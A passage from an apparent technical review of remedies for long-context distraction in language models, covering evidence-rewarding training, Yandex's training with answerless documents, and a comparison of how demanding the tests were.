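Supervised fine-tuning greatly lowered both Qwen models' scores, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the models losing earlier skills. Training that rewarded the evidence as well as the answer gave every model its best average score, but that score was only about two points higher than with training that rewarded the answer alone. For the largest model, a different prompt did almost as well without any training.

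The extra reward makes sense because a model can reach the right answer from memory or by luck while ignoring the evidence, and rewarding only the answer would reinforce this. Lee and colleagues also found that misleading text appeared less often in the model's reasoning as training progressed. But the main comparison leaves out the trained models' scores without distractors, so some of the gain may come from general improvement.

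The extra reward did not consistently help on the multi-hop questions, where hard distractors had done the most damage. On MuSiQue, the DeepSeek model's score rose from 8.1 to 34.3 with the answer reward alone, but only to 30.3 with both rewards.

One of the paper's largest reported gains also seems to be miscalculated. With random documents, the paper lists an average of 55.5 for Qwen3-4B after training with both rewards, up from 35.7, a gain of 55%. But the harmonic mean of the eleven listed scores is 44.6, a gain of 25%.

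The method requires training questions with known helpful passages and a second model to check whether the reasoning used them. NoisyBench did not systematically vary input length, so these results do not show whether the benefit holds in very long documents.

### Training on documents without the answer

Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes how training for long inputs made a model easier to distract. Yandex trained the model on questions whose answers were always in the supplied documents. The model's scores on standard long-input tests rose, but it came to rely too heavily on whatever documents it received.

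Yandex tested a model on factual questions that it had to answer from memory, asking each question once without documents and once with documents that were related to the subject but did not contain the answer. The documents lowered the score by 30% to 40%. After the model was trained on questions accompanied by irrelevant documents, the relative loss was 10%.

This is a large improvement on a common problem in search, where a model may be able to answer from memory but receives only unhelpful results. The test documents contained no evidence, so the test did not measure whether a model can find evidence among confusing facts. A model could do well by ignoring the documents, which would be a mistake when one of them contained a newer or more reliable answer. A second test with the answer in one document would show whether the training made the model more selective or only more likely to answer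 from memory.

### How demanding the tests were

The experiments differ widely in the text that competed with the evidence and in the length of the input.

| Remedy | Competing text | Longest input in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Recite, then answer | Unrelated essays, or passages from other questions | 26,000 for essays, 128,000 for passages |
| Retrieval gate | Mostly passages from other questions | 512,000 |
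| SSMax and document selection | Documents chosen to resemble the right one | About 950,000 for MS MARCO |
| DySCO | Similar connections, or near-identical conversations | 32,000 for connections, 128,000 for conversations |
| Rationale-aware reward | Distractors written for each question | Not varied |
| Yandex's training | Related documents, with no evidence present | Not stated |

SSMax, document selection and DySCO have had the most relevant tests, which used long inputs containing similar text. All the tests used fairly small open models, and in most of them the amount of similar text grew with length. None inserted a fixed set of handwritten confusing facts, as LV-Eval and *Context Rot* did, so they do not show how much of the loss from such facts these remedies would recover.

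Outdated values need a different kind of filter, because an old blood pressure reading matches a question about blood pressure as well as the latest one does. A relevance search would keep both, and raising the model's attention to both would not identify the current one. If the records have dates or a reliable order, a program can discard the old readings before they reach the model. For free text, the method with the best evidence is still the fake exchange that Wang and Sun inserted after the earlier updates.
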